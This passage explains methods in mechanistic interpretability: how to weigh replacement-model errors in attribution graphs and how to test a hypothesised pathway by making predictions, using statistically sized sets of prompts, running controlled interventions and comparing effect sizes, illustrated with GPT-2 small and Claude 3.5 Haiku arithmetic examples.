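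Replacements for attention have errors too. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that every replacement layer explained more than 60% of the variance in the output it imitated, which could still leave nearly 40% unexplained. The attention replacements did worse in the middle layers.

These errors make it especially hard to compare prompts. If a pathway appears in one prompt's graph but not in another's, the model may not have used it on the second prompt, or the transcoder may have failed to capture it. Researchers should check whether the error nodes have more influence on the second prompt before calling the pathway context-dependent.

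Using the model's own neurons avoids this problem, since a graph with all of them has a replacement score of 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features closely resemble neurons anyway. At practical sizes of 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, while another did not. But the score measures only how much influence passes through readable nodes, so a high score doesn't confirm that the graph has the right mechanism.

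### Testing a proposed switch

Tracing one prompt gives a researcher a hypothesis about what turns an edge on. To test it, the researcher should first write down the condition and predict which new prompts will activate the edge. For the "second item" pathway in GPT-2 small, the researcher would predict that the signal appears whenever the answer is the second of two names, even in wordings that Franco and colleagues did not use, and disappears when the names swap places.

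Testing a proposed rule on more new prompts gives a tighter limit on how often it could fail. If the rule works on one randomly chosen prompt, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on less than 95% of similar prompts. If it works on all 59 of 59 randomly chosen prompts, that upper limit falls below 5%. The prompts must also represent the range of contexts the rule is supposed to cover, since 59 versions of one template would provide little evidence about other sentences.

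The next step is to intervene on the signal alone. Removing the "second item" signal should reduce attention to "Kelly" and lower that name's logit, but have little effect when the answer comes first. Adding the matching signals to a prompt that lacks them should increase attention to the marked name. Random signals of the same size would provide a control. The main test would let later components respond as usual, and a separate test would check whether other heads compensate.

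The size and direction of the effects should also match the hypothesis. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem 36 + 59 and suppressed the features that represent a final digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Suppressing the features for a final 9 should likewise have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly identified features that control the last digit, but it did not fully predict the effect of suppressing them.
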